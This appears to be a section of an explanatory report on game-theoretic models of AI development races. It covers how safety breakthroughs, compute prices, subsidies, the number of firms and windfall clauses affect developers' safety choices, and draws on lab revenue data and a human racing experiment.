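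Equalising one resource can also widen the gap between developers. In the bottom row of the table, equalising compute would leave the developer with more staff ahead by 0.35 and raise its safety level from 0 to 0.69. A policy on chips can therefore have opposite effects in two races, even if the same developer has more chips in both.

These results depend on the same assumptions as the lead-over-enmity rule, including that capabilities are public and that the highest score always wins. If luck also affects who wins, levelling capabilities reduces safety less. For example, under the logit form that Emery-Xu and colleagues use, two equally capable developers with an enmity of 0.5 still choose a safety level of 0.4 when decisiveness is 10.

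The result also depends on the weights given to compute and staff, and on how much safety work reduces capability. If compute accounted for 80% of capability and staff for 20%, a developer with twice the compute and half the staff would lead by 0.42 and choose a safety level of 0.83. If full safety reduced capability by half a unit instead of one, a leader with equal staff would need only about 1.6 times its rival's compute.

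Because capability in this example rises with the logarithm of compute, the gap between developers depends only on the ratio of their compute, and doubling every developer's compute leaves it unchanged. If capability rose in direct proportion to compute, the same doubling would double the gap and make the leader safer. The example also fixes in advance how much a developer gives up for safety, whereas a real developer decides how much of its compute to use for it.

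### Why developers spend a safety breakthrough on speed

Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe study that decision in the safety-performance trade-off model. A developer's resources limit the performance it can reach at each level of safety. Performance means how capable the finished system is, and better performance makes a developer more competitive.

A breakthrough in safety research improves this trade-off, so a developer can either keep the same performance with less risk or build a more capable system at a similar risk. Modeling Cooperation, a group that built an interactive version of the model, describes a case in which every company learns how to make its AI safer, yet several years later the systems are as risky as before because the companies used the breakthrough to build more powerful systems and outcompete each other. Economists call this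 risk compensation. Drivers who wear seat belts may also take more risks, but that usually cancels only part of the benefit, while competition can cancel all of it.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, put a related trade-off into formulas. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety:

performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

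safety = A × (compute for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

Safety here means the odds that a developer's system causes no disaster, so a safety of 9 means a 90% chance of no disaster. A and B measure how productive compute is in each use, and α and β measure how well each use scales. θ measures how much harder it gets to make a system safe as the system becomes more capable. It can be negative if only safe systems perform well, as may be true of self-driving cars.

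A developer's chance of winning equals its share of everyone's total performance. The winner gets 1 if nobody causes a disaster, and the losers get 0. A disaster reduces every developer's payoff by a further amount, which can be 0. In the main version, each developer's system can cause a disaster whether or not that developer wins.

Suppose that two identical developers have α and β both equal to 0.5, as in one of the paper's examples, and that they lose only the prize if there is a disaster. Each system begins with a 10% chance of causing one, for a total risk of 19%. If a breakthrough doubles A and the developers change nothing else, the total risk falls to 10%. But solving the payoffs shows that they use part of the breakthrough to improve performance, so in equilibrium the risk falls only to 12% when θ is 0 and 14% when θ is 2. When θ is 2, each developer spends 22% less compute on safety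 and 25% more on performance.

Gan finds a similar pattern in a quite different model. When safety research becomes 25% more productive, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% if the three laboratories kept half their compute in capability research. Instead, they raise that share to 61%, and the risk falls only to 66%. For the larger improvements Gan tries, faster racing cancels 26% to 34% of the safety gain. Some of this response would occur without a race. Under a common rule that maximises the laboratories' joint payoff, capability research also rises, from 0.06% to 0.22% of compute, although the risk still falls.

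Modeling Cooperation points to an exception. Developers that care little about safety may already find further performance too expensive. If so, they can't use a safety breakthrough to go faster, and it makes them safer instead. Small safety improvements may therefore do more good among reckless developers than among moderately careful ones, which still have room to take more risk. The exception is weaker if the same research also makes higher performance possible.

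An advance in capability research can have the reverse effect, depending on θ. *Safety and performance with competing managers*, an online essay on Jensen and colleagues' model, sets θ at 0 and finds that a higher B raises both developers' performance but leaves safety unchanged. Neither developer puts its savings into safety, because its rival would benefit equally from the safer outcome and would also pull ahead in performance. When θ is above 0, a higher B is equivalent to a lower A in the model's formulas. In the example with a total risk of 19%, doubling B raises the risk to 27% if θ is 1.

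### Cheaper compute for everyone

Jensen and colleagues consider a fall in the price of compute for every developer. If the developers are identical, cheaper compute makes the race safer when θ is below α ÷ β and more dangerous when θ is above it, because doubling both uses of compute multiplies the odds of safety by 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are 0.5, this doubling raises the odds by 41% when θ is 0, leaves them unchanged when θ is 1, and lowers them by 29% when θ is 2.

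The next table continues the example of two identical developers. The value of A differs between rows so that every row starts with the same total risk. The last column shows a policy that halves the price of compute only when developers use it for safety. The 2023 paper does not analyse this policy.

| θ | Total risk at the original price | All compute at half price | Only safety compute at half price |
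|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 15% | 15% |
| 1 | 19% | 19% | 16% |
| 2 | 19% | 22% | 16% |

A general cut in the price of compute helps only when safety doesn't become much harder as performance grows. A price cut only for safety compute lowers the risk in all three rows, because it doesn't also make performance cheaper.

The share of compute that developers spend on safety is a poor guide to how safe the race is. After the general price cut, that share falls from 17% to 14% when θ is 0, and the race becomes safer. When θ is 2, the share rises from 25% to 30%, but the race becomes more dangerous, because the systems have become more capable and need much more safety work. A laboratory's growing safety budget therefore doesn't show that its systems are getting safer.

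A regulator may struggle to subsidise safety compute alone, because the same chips can train a more powerful model. Jensen's summary of the paper, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, suggests giving a discount to developers that pass a safety audit, and describes this as probably much better than just changing the price of compute. The discount would depend on the audit's findings rather than on how a developer labelled its spending. The audit would still have to become stricter as systems became more capable. Otherwise, developers could pass it and spend the savings on performance.

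Whether more compute would help safety therefore depends largely on the value of θ. Jensen and colleagues cite work by Bai and colleagues in which helpful and harmless language models scaled similarly with size, which is some reason to think safety can keep up. But they also say far less research has been done on how safety scales than on how performance does. Tests that existing models can pass may reveal little about how hard it would be to control a much more capable one.

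### Subsidising one developer

When developers are unequal, it matters which one gets cheaper compute. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy to one developer can make the probability of disaster as low as a regulator likes, provided that a disaster leaves developers worse off than losing the prize. The others become practically unable to compete, so the subsidised developer can focus on safety instead of performance. Unless θ is low, however, the probability of disaster rises before it falls as the subsidy grows.

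When every developer's system carries its own risk, the result for very large subsidies also requires θ to be above 0. A follower with no chance of winning builds a weak system, which is cheap to make safe if θ is positive. If θ is 0, a weaker system is no cheaper to make safe. The follower then buys safety only until the next unit costs more than it is worth, so some risk remains however large the leader's subsidy.

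For moderate subsidies, the paper considers a leader that gets twice as much performance as its rival from the same compute, and a subsidy that halves one developer's price:

- If safety becomes much harder as performance grows, helping the leader is safer than helping the follower. The leader faces less pressure and can spend more on safety. If θ is very high, giving no subsidy at all is safer still.
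- If θ is low and each system carries its own risk, helping the follower is safer. Both developers are willing to invest in safety, and a wider gap would push the follower to cut corners.
- If only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the leader is the better choice whenever θ is above −1.

In the earlier levelling example, every increase in the leader's compute made the race safer until the leader tested in full. In Jensen and colleagues' model, a wider gap can make the race less safe, because the follower can still win by luck and its system may cause a disaster even if it loses. They add in their summary that safety can be especially poor when one developer has only a small advantage.

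It can also be safer to help the less careful developer. In one simulation, one developer correctly estimates how hard safety is and the other underestimates it. If only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the first developer is safer when the second's error is large, but helping the second can be safer when the error is smaller. When developers instead differ in how much they would lose in a disaster, it is often safer to help the one with less to lose. The more careful developer responds by cutting fewer corners, whereas its rival would cut more if the careful developer got the help.

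Jensen and colleagues find these equilibria with a program that starts from a guess, lets each developer choose its best response to the others' latest choices, and repeats until nobody changes. They test each claim on a large but finite set of values, so the claims describe patterns in the model but have not been proven. Developers in the model also can't leave the race, which matters most when subsidies are large enough that a real follower would consider quitting.

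### Splitting a fixed pool of resources

A government could also merge developers or break them up. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide resources between speed and safety as they race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause disaster when it does.

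A simple calculation, separate from their model, shows how this can happen. Suppose that n equal developers share a pool of resources. Each developer's chance of winning is its share of all the resources spent on speed, and the chance of disaster is the fraction of its own resources that the winner spent on speed. A safe win is worth 1 and any other result is worth 0. In equilibrium, each developer spends the fraction (n − 1) ÷ (2n − 1) on speed, which is 0 for a single developer, 33% for two, 40% for three and 47% for ten. The fraction rises because each developer has less to lose by taking risks when it has more rivals.

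Splitting the pool may also mean that every developer needs its own tests, which the calculation leaves out. If a complete set of tests takes four units of resources and the pool contains twelve, a single developer can test in full with a third of the pool. Three developers with four units each would use everything they have to do the same. Sharing test methods would reduce this duplication, but each developer would still have to test its own system.

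Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical number of firms. Below it, firms expect to gain from reaching AGI, while above it they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Racing is still rational for a firm if staying out would leave it worse off.

Suppose that AGI has a 40% chance of causing a disaster whoever builds it, that a disaster costs every firm 2, and that a safe AGI is worth 1 to its builder and nothing to anyone else. Building it is worth 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so a firm with no rivals would not build it. But a firm that stays out while a rival builds it can expect −0.8. If it joins and has an even chance of winning, it can expect 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5. Dziuda gives the same explanation in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where she and Bueno de Mesquita work. She says a disaster would affect a firm whether or not it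 took part, so it may as well try to win.

Giving every firm more resources makes AGI arrive sooner. Whether doing so raises or lowers the chance that AGI causes disaster depends on the same critical number of firms. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because each can do more safety work alongside its capability research, but they make the outcome more dangerous when there are many. A limit on compute could therefore reduce the risk in a crowded race and increase it in a race between two or three firms.

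The abstract gives no figure for the critical number. Its results cover how many firms there are and how much each has, but not the gap between a leader and a follower. They therefore support the claim that a fragmented industry is more dangerous, but don't show whether a regulator should take compute from the leader or from the follower. The result on splitting also depends on the pool being fixed, and may not hold if each new firm brings its own compute, as in Gan's model.

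### Tests that need people

Jensen and colleagues leave staff out of their model to keep it simple. They also argue that compute plays a larger role in AI than physical capital does in other kinds of research, and that firms can adjust equipment more easily than labour after a price change. The difficulty of adjusting labour also suggests why staff might matter for safety. If experienced testers are scarce, money for testing may raise their wages without adding many tests.

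How far extra staff or compute moves the threshold depends on whether people or machines limit the speed of testing. In the earlier example, ten months of tests that reduced risk at a steady rate required a lead of five months at an enmity of 0.5. If staff are the limit and those tests occupy 10 specialists, hiring another 10 would cut the testing time to five months and the required lead to two and a half.

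More compute for both developers can instead lead to less testing. Suppose that the leader has 10 specialists and is six months ahead, so it tests in full. Both developers then double their compute and move twice as fast. This shortens the lead to three months, but the specialists still need ten months for the tests. The lead is now shorter than the five months required, so the leader cuts safety, even though its share of compute and its technical advantage have not changed. In Gan's model, doubling research compute increases speed by only 41%, so the lead would shrink to about 4.2 months, which is still too short.

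If the tests needed only compute, doubling compute could halve their length to five months. The leader would then need a lead of two and a half months and would have three, which is enough. Growth in compute is therefore more dangerous when human work limits the speed of testing. Hiring more testers, or automating part of their work, would shorten the lead that the leader needs.

Gan comes closest to separating staff from compute, by assuming that half of ordinary safety learning needs no compute. The other half grows with the square root of the share of compute that a laboratory spends on safety. Quadrupling that share makes a laboratory learn 1.5 times as fast, and cutting it to zero halves the original rate. The part that needs no compute could represent people thinking and writing, but Gan doesn't model staff separately. Every laboratory gets this part at the same rate, so none can gain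 an advantage by hiring better safety researchers. The equations allow stronger AI models to change the productivity of safety research, but the main calibration holds it constant.

### How unequal are developers today?

Estimates of compute show large differences between developers, but not how much any of them uses for tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, based on the electrical capacity that the company disclosed. Epoch AI is less certain about Anthropic, which had significantly fewer than OpenAI but probably more than 1 million. The two companies and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million.

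Google's position is harder to establish because its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, shares the company's chips with cloud customers and Google's other businesses. Epoch AI estimates that Google holds the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world total. If Google DeepMind used half of them, it would have more compute than OpenAI had at the end of 2025, but if it used a fifth, it would have about as much as the lower estimate for Anthropic.

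These differences can change quickly. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold each year and OpenAI's threefold. If OpenAI began with 1.7 times as much compute as Anthropic and each company's compute grew in line with its spending, Anthropic would catch up in a little under two years. This is only an illustration, because prices and growth rates will probably change before then.

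In the invented example with equal staff, a 1.7-fold advantage in compute would support a safety level of about 0.53, and the full lead threshold was 2.7-fold. Nobody has fitted these numbers to real companies, and the estimates for Anthropic and Google are too uncertain to establish the size of any lead.

The developers with the most advanced models often don't own their chips. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent compute from cloud companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that Anthropic rents some of its compute from Google, which also owns a competing laboratory. A cloud company can therefore change the gap between developers by offering one of them cheaper or earlier access. Jensen and colleagues model this kind of influence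 by letting a supplier charge each developer a different price.

Staff numbers would need similar care. Epoch AI's company database covers staff as well as compute, but a developer's total headcount includes salespeople, engineers and managers. The threshold depends on how many people can run the tests that machines can't, and on how much capability research the developer gives up by assigning them to that work.

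## How much depends on the winner taking most of the payoff?

More compute or staff improves a developer's chance of finishing first, but how much that matters depends on what the other developers get. In the first example of two evenly matched developers, the risk threshold fell from about 17% to 6% when the loser received half of the winner's payoff instead of nothing. Gan's model separates the pressure of the prize from other reasons to hurry.

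### What a month of delay costs

Gan models the period from the arrival of an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to the arrival of one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three identical laboratories each choose a fixed share of their compute to spend on capability research. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and customers get the rest. At the end, each laboratory has a business worth 1, and one also wins a commercial prize worth 3, so each loser has a quarter of what the winner has. A catastrophe at any laboratory leaves all three with nothing.

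Delay helps because safety knowledge grows with time. In Gan's main scenario, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage to 36% of what it would have been. Delay also keeps dangerous systems in use for longer, but in this scenario the benefit of the extra knowledge is larger.

If one laboratory finished a month later, it would lose 0.25% of its expected payoff because the payoff would arrive later, and another 2.5% because it would be less likely to win the prize. The 2.5% is the decisiveness of the contest (7.5% a month) multiplied by the rivals' combined chance of winning (two thirds) and by the prize's share of the industry's total value (half).

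The laboratory therefore loses 2.75% by delaying a month. Each laboratory contributes a third of the danger, so its delay removes only a third of the hazard that a month's delay by all three would remove. It will accept the delay only if a month's delay by all three would lower cumulative hazard by 3 × 2.75, or about 8.3 percentage points. A cut of that size would lower a 75% risk of catastrophe to about 73%.

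With N laboratories, a monthly discount rate r, decisiveness κ and a prize share π, the hurdle is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

For three laboratories, this gives the earlier sum of 0.25 points for impatience, 0.50 for ignored harm to rivals and 7.5 for the contest.

Under a common rule, all three laboratories use the same research share. One still wins the prize, but none can improve its odds by hurrying, and the share is set by counting the whole hazard, so only the 0.25 points for impatience remain.

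| Scenario | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Race with half the decisiveness | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Race with twice the decisiveness | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
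| Two laboratories race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five laboratories race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The common rule maximises the laboratories' joint payoff, so it leaves out losses to everyone else and any benefit to customers from faster progress. The results for different numbers of laboratories assume that each has its own compute.

The prize share and decisiveness appear in the formula only as a product, so halving either one has the same effect.

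| What a loser has, compared with the winner | Compute spent on capability research | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.33% | 12% |
| Half | 8% | 49% |
| A quarter | 50% | 75% |
| A tenth | 95% | 81% |

Raising the loser's payoff from a quarter of the winner's to half lowers the risk much more than cutting the payoff to a tenth raises the risk. This is partly because laboratories in the last row have already put all the compute they can into capability research.

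### Restraint, open publication and the White House Accord

If one laboratory alone cut its research share to 0.06%, its two rivals would slow from 50% to 35%, because each would already have nearly an even chance of winning and so less to gain from extra speed. The risk would fall to 57%, a reduction 27% as large as the one a common rule achieves. Gan also finds that rivals can speed up in response to a small slowdown if the prize is worth less than three times a laboratory's own business. A pledge by all three to slow down wouldn't hold, because each would gain by breaking it.

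Open publication would work as well as a common rule if every laboratory published every capability finding immediately, because none could then get ahead. A laboratory that did more research would bring the finish closer and raise the hazard for all three in the same proportion, so it would choose the pace that the common rule would set. Actual publication would fall short of this because laboratories publish late, keep some findings private and have foreign rivals who can use what they publish.

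This result is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which evenly matched developers do no safety work at all. In that model, a developer that cuts safety gets ahead of its rival, whereas under Gan's version of open publication, the rival would immediately share any progress the developer made.

Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the US President and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Each company agreed to have internal controls on its models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI.

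In the model, the accord doesn't change any laboratory's reasons to race. Audits could still lead to more safety work. If every laboratory spent 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%, even though they would respond by putting all their remaining compute into capability research. If they also followed a common rule on research, the risk would be 4%.

In the model, nothing an auditor finds can affect a laboratory's speed or payoff, so the prediction that the accord won't slow the race follows almost directly from the assumptions. In practice, an auditor who found a serious fault might delay a release. Gan acknowledges that the model doesn't measure how well the monitoring would work.

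### Where the 7.5 points come from

The 7.5 points attributed to the contest are a remainder, not measured directly. Gan assumes that racing laboratories use half of their compute for research. At that share, a month's delay by all three would reduce the hazard by 8.3 points. Impatience and ignored harm explain only 0.75 points of the laboratories' refusal to wait, so the contest is fitted to account for the rest.

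Any other motive for speed would be counted in the same remainder. For example, laboratories in the model earn nothing from customers before the end of the period, but a real one might hurry because a better model brings in revenue immediately. The size of the part attributed to the contest also depends on the share of compute that laboratories are assumed to put into research. If racing laboratories put in only a quarter, Gan's fitted decisiveness drops by about a fifth and the racing risk falls to 66%.

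The results also depend on the assumed risk and length of the race. Gan takes the 75% risk at full speed and the 18-month race from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the full-speed risk were 25%, a racing laboratory would accept a month of delay in exchange for a 1.7-point reduction in risk, and a common rule would lower the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69.

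If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, developers' impatience and the harm they ignore would be enough to push research above half of compute, even without a contest for the prize. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers that give median risks of 5% to 10%. The researchers weren't asked about a race at full speed, which may well be more dangerous than average. But if developers believed a full-speed race was only this risky, sharing the prize equally would not stop them from racing in this model.

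The share of the extra risk attributed to the contest also depends on the order in which the causes are removed. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each laboratory first had to take into account all the harm from its own research, the risk would fall to 33%, and removing the contest after that would close the remaining 39% of the gap.

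The two answers differ because the effects of the two causes multiply. A laboratory that ignores two thirds of the harm needs three times the reduction in risk before it will give up any advantage, so a 2.5% loss in the contest requires a reduction of 7.5 points. The average of the two orders is 65%, or 44% if the full-speed risk is 25%.

Gan's results don't show the effect of a lead, because the laboratories are identical. Applying the same payoff formula to unequal laboratories gives a rough idea, assuming each still carries a third of the danger. The table shows how much a month of delay would have to reduce the hazard before each laboratory would accept it.

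| Leader's head start over two level rivals | Leader's hurdle | Each follower's hurdle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 points | 8.3 points |
| 12 months | 7.0 points | 7.8 points |
| 24 months | 4.6 points | 6.1 points |

The leader is more willing to wait than the followers, as in most of the models with a head start. But even a year's lead lowers the leader's hurdle by only about 15%.

### A disaster that both players share

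In Gan's model, laboratories weigh the danger against the prize, so greater danger can slow them down. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the size of the disaster has no effect on the decision to move first. Two players compete to deploy AGI. The first to do so pays a cost I and, with probability π, has a safe system worth V. Otherwise, the system ruins both players, at a cost of D to each. If the second player gets nothing from the other's success, the payoffs are:

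- Moving first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Waiting while the rival moves first: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from ruin, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels. Moving first is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

Suppose the system has an 80% chance of being safe, deploying it lowers the deployer's payoff by 10, and ruin lowers each player's payoff by 200. If a safe system is worth 50 to the player who deploys it, the expected payoff is −10 for moving first and −40 for waiting for the rival to move. Each player would rather move first, although both would be better off if nobody deployed, since each would then get 0.

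In this example, moving first beats following once the system is worth more than 12.5, but it has a positive expected payoff only above 62.5. The paper calls the range in between the "suicide region". If the loss from ruin were 400 instead of 200, the lower threshold would stay at 12.5 and the upper one would rise to 112.5. The paper therefore predicts that if a limited accident only convinced the players that a disaster would be worse than they had thought, it would not slow the race.

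The loss from ruin cancels out of a player's comparison only if the rival is about to deploy an equally dangerous system. A player that expected its rival to wait would compare −10 from deploying with 0 from waiting, and would wait too. Both players waiting is therefore also a Nash equilibrium in the example. The comparison also covers only a single moment, so it leaves out the safety that both could gain by continuing their research.

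The paper defends its assumption by considering a race already under way, in which each player expects the other to keep accelerating. It contrasts this with a 2025 RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players decide before the race begins and mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misalignment exceeds the first mover's gain. Fudenberg and Koh also found that a high enough hazard rules out permanent racing when firms can respond to each other. The suicide region therefore describes a rush at the end of a race better than it describes the whole race.

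The loss from ruin matters again when the two systems differ in safety. If a player thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has only a 70% chance, moving first reduces the chance of ruin by 10 percentage points, which is worth 20 in the example. That is more than the cost of deployment, so the player would deploy even a system with no economic value. If it thought its rival's system had a 90% chance of being safe, it would wait until its own was worth 37.5. Developers that believe they are more careful than their rivals may therefore be in the greatest hurry to deploy, and this effect grows stronger the more they fear a disaster.

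Sharing the prize reduces the advantage of moving first. In the example with equally safe systems, the suicide region would close if the second player received 44% of the system's value, or 47% if ruin cost 400. The required share approaches half as the disaster gets worse. A penalty that only the first mover pays also works, because a player can avoid it by waiting. But to make a player wait until deployment benefits the players jointly, the penalty for an unsafe system would have to be twice what ruin costs each player, which no company or state could pay.

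### Sharing the winner's profit

Bova and colleagues add a windfall clause to Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the leader tests in full once its lead equals its rival's enmity. Under the clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, developers promise in advance to give a set part of any extremely large AI profits to good causes.

Under the clause, a developer that wins keeps less, and one that loses sees part of the prize go to causes it values. The gap between winning and losing shrinks, which has the same effect on the race as lower enmity. If the developers pledge a fraction τ of the prize and value donated money at a fraction v of money they keep, the effective enmity is

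enmity × (1 − τ) ÷ (1 − τ + τv).

In the earlier example, with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader could maintain a safety level of only 0.6. Suppose that both developers pledge half of the prize and value each donated dollar at 80% of a dollar they keep. Effective enmity falls to 0.28, so a lead of 0.3 is now large enough for the leader to test in full.

| | Leader's safety level | Leader's expected payoff | Runner-up's expected payoff |
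|---|---|---|---|
| No clause | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Half of the prize pledged | 1 | 0.90 | 0.65 |

The leader gives away half of its prize and still gains, because it no longer faces a 40% chance of disaster. If a leader that already tests in full signed, its payoff would fall from 1 to 0.90. The clause therefore appeals most to developers in close races, which are also the most dangerous. If the developers are exactly level, though, only pledging the whole prize makes them safe in this model.

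Bova and colleagues let the clause take effect only once every developer has signed, so none gives up money while its rivals keep theirs. They find that when capabilities are public and the leader is not yet fully safe, some pledge benefits everyone as long as developers value donated money at least half as much as money they keep. With an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 2, two developers that don't yet know who is ahead would pledge the whole prize if they valued donated money at least about 60% as much as money they keep.

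All of this requires the winner to pay. Bova and colleagues note that a company with such profits might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. They also assume that the prize can be divided, which is reasonable for money, but a state racing for military superiority could hardly share it with its rivals.

### How long a lead lasts

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests of language models into one score. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes of leader since February 2024, with a median time in the lead of about seven weeks.

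These figures are for individual models, and a developer keeps its lead when its new model overtakes its old one. On Epoch AI's scores, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro overtook its own GPT-5.4 Pro in April 2026. The scores are also imprecise. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, but the range of error for each was about 158 to 170.

The latest results are just as close. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 to Claude Fable 5.1's 164, though Claude was ahead in software engineering. In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174. By 26 November, OpenAI's best public model had matched it, according to Parekh (2026) in the technology newsletter *AI*.

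The leader varied by ranking. Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to lead the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (PYMNTS, *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*). In the week to 22 November, Gemini 4 Carbon was first overall on Arena, where users vote on anonymous answers, while Claude Fable 5.2 led in front-end web development (ITHome, *AI 大模型周榜*, 2026).

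Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the frontier by an average of four months, or 8 points on Epoch AI's index. At that rate, Astra's 2-point lead equaled about one month. In Gan's model, a one-month lead over two equally matched rivals raises a laboratory's chance of winning only from 33% to 35%, which would barely make it more patient. Developers may have stronger models that they haven't released, so the real gaps could be larger.

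### What second place has paid

In 2025, OpenAI earned $13 billion, nearly three times as much as Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI*. Anthropic then overtook OpenAI. The table uses Anthropic's figures from Financial Express' *Anthropic vs OpenAI* and OpenAI's 2026 figures from The Information, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public*.

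| Period | OpenAI's revenue | Anthropic's revenue | Second place as a share of first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $13 billion | $4.6 billion | 35% |
| First nine months of 2026 | $22.4 billion | $33.2 billion | 67% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $17 billion | 59% |

Anthropic's revenue grew roughly tenfold in each of 2024 and 2025, while it was still behind OpenAI. OpenAI's revenue also kept growing after it lost the lead, from $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $10 billion in the third. The comparison is rough because Anthropic counts the full value of certain sales through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share and hasn't published full accounts.

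More recent figures are annualised, meaning they scale up revenue from a short period to a full year. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI gave investors a figure of $50 billion that month and expected to reach $70 billion by the end of the year, according to Financial Express.

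Anthropic had more revenue than OpenAI in 2026, even though OpenAI's models often had the highest score on Epoch AI's index of overall capability. Hindustan Times attributes Anthropic's growth to coding agents, and Lee found that Claude was ahead in software engineering. A developer may therefore gain more from leading in the work that customers pay for than from having the best model overall.

Gan assumes that losers get a quarter of the winner's payoff, but developers in second place have so far earned more than that. If losers got 60% and decisiveness stayed the same, the hurdle for a month of delay would fall from 8.3 points to about 3.5. But Gan chooses the prize first and then fits decisiveness to the assumed speed of the race, so a smaller prize would lead to a higher decisiveness and the hurdle would still be 8.3 points. Revenue figures therefore can't settle the size of the hurdle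 without separate evidence of how much a developer loses by delaying.

The figures also cover only the two companies with the largest sales. If customers buy mainly from a few leading developers, the one that would lose most from a delay may be the one about to drop out of that group, rather than the leader. We also can't use today's sales to test the assumption in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that second place is worth almost nothing, because that paper is about a future AGI that would let its owner dominate rivals militarily as well as commercially.

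## Do people and language models in experiments behave as predicted?

In an experiment, researchers can set the payoffs and watch what players do, whereas revenue figures can't show how a developer would have acted with a different lead or a different risk of disaster. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han ran such an experiment with human players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), and *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026) covers the same game with language models. People tended to follow their rivals into unsafe choices, as the theory predicts, but they responded much less to the size of the risk than it predicts. The evidence that players who are behind take more risk is weaker than the first paper's title suggests.

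### The game and its payoff rule

The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 340 completed the experiment. Each played one race against a stranger. In every round, both players chose either Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so its expected length was nine rounds.

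The payoffs in each round matched the earlier two-company example. The lowest was 0.6, for a Safe player with an Unsafe rival, and the highest was 2.4, for that rival. Whoever had moved furthest at the end won a prize of 100, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. Everyone who finished also received a fixed £2, and bonuses could reach £5.

The winner then faced a risk of a "setback" that would wipe out everything it had earned in the race. This risk was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Tied players each faced their own risk, but a loser faced none, however often it had chosen Unsafe.

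The table gives a player's expected payoff if both players make the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Safe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Unsafe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 5.4 | 109.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 5.4 | 48.6 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 5.4 | 12.2 | 6.8 |

Players can do better by mixing Safe and Unsafe moves. Against a rival that always chooses Safe, a single Unsafe move wins the prize. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, that winner's setback risk would be 10%. Against a rival that always chooses Unsafe, a player facing the same maximum risk does better by losing on purpose. If it chooses Safe once and Unsafe afterwards, it finishes half a step behind, with an expected payoff of 16.6 and no setback risk, compared with an expected payoff of 6.8 for a tie.

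Choosing Unsafe earns a player 1.4 more than choosing Safe in every round, whatever the rival does, so a player that is sure to lose has no reason to choose Safe. For a player that is sure to win a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, one more Unsafe round adds 6.7 percentage points to its setback risk, which reduces its expected payoff of roughly 110 by about 7. The rule thus gives followers more reason than leaders to choose Unsafe, even when they cannot catch up. In most race models, by contrast, a follower cuts safety because it might then win the race.

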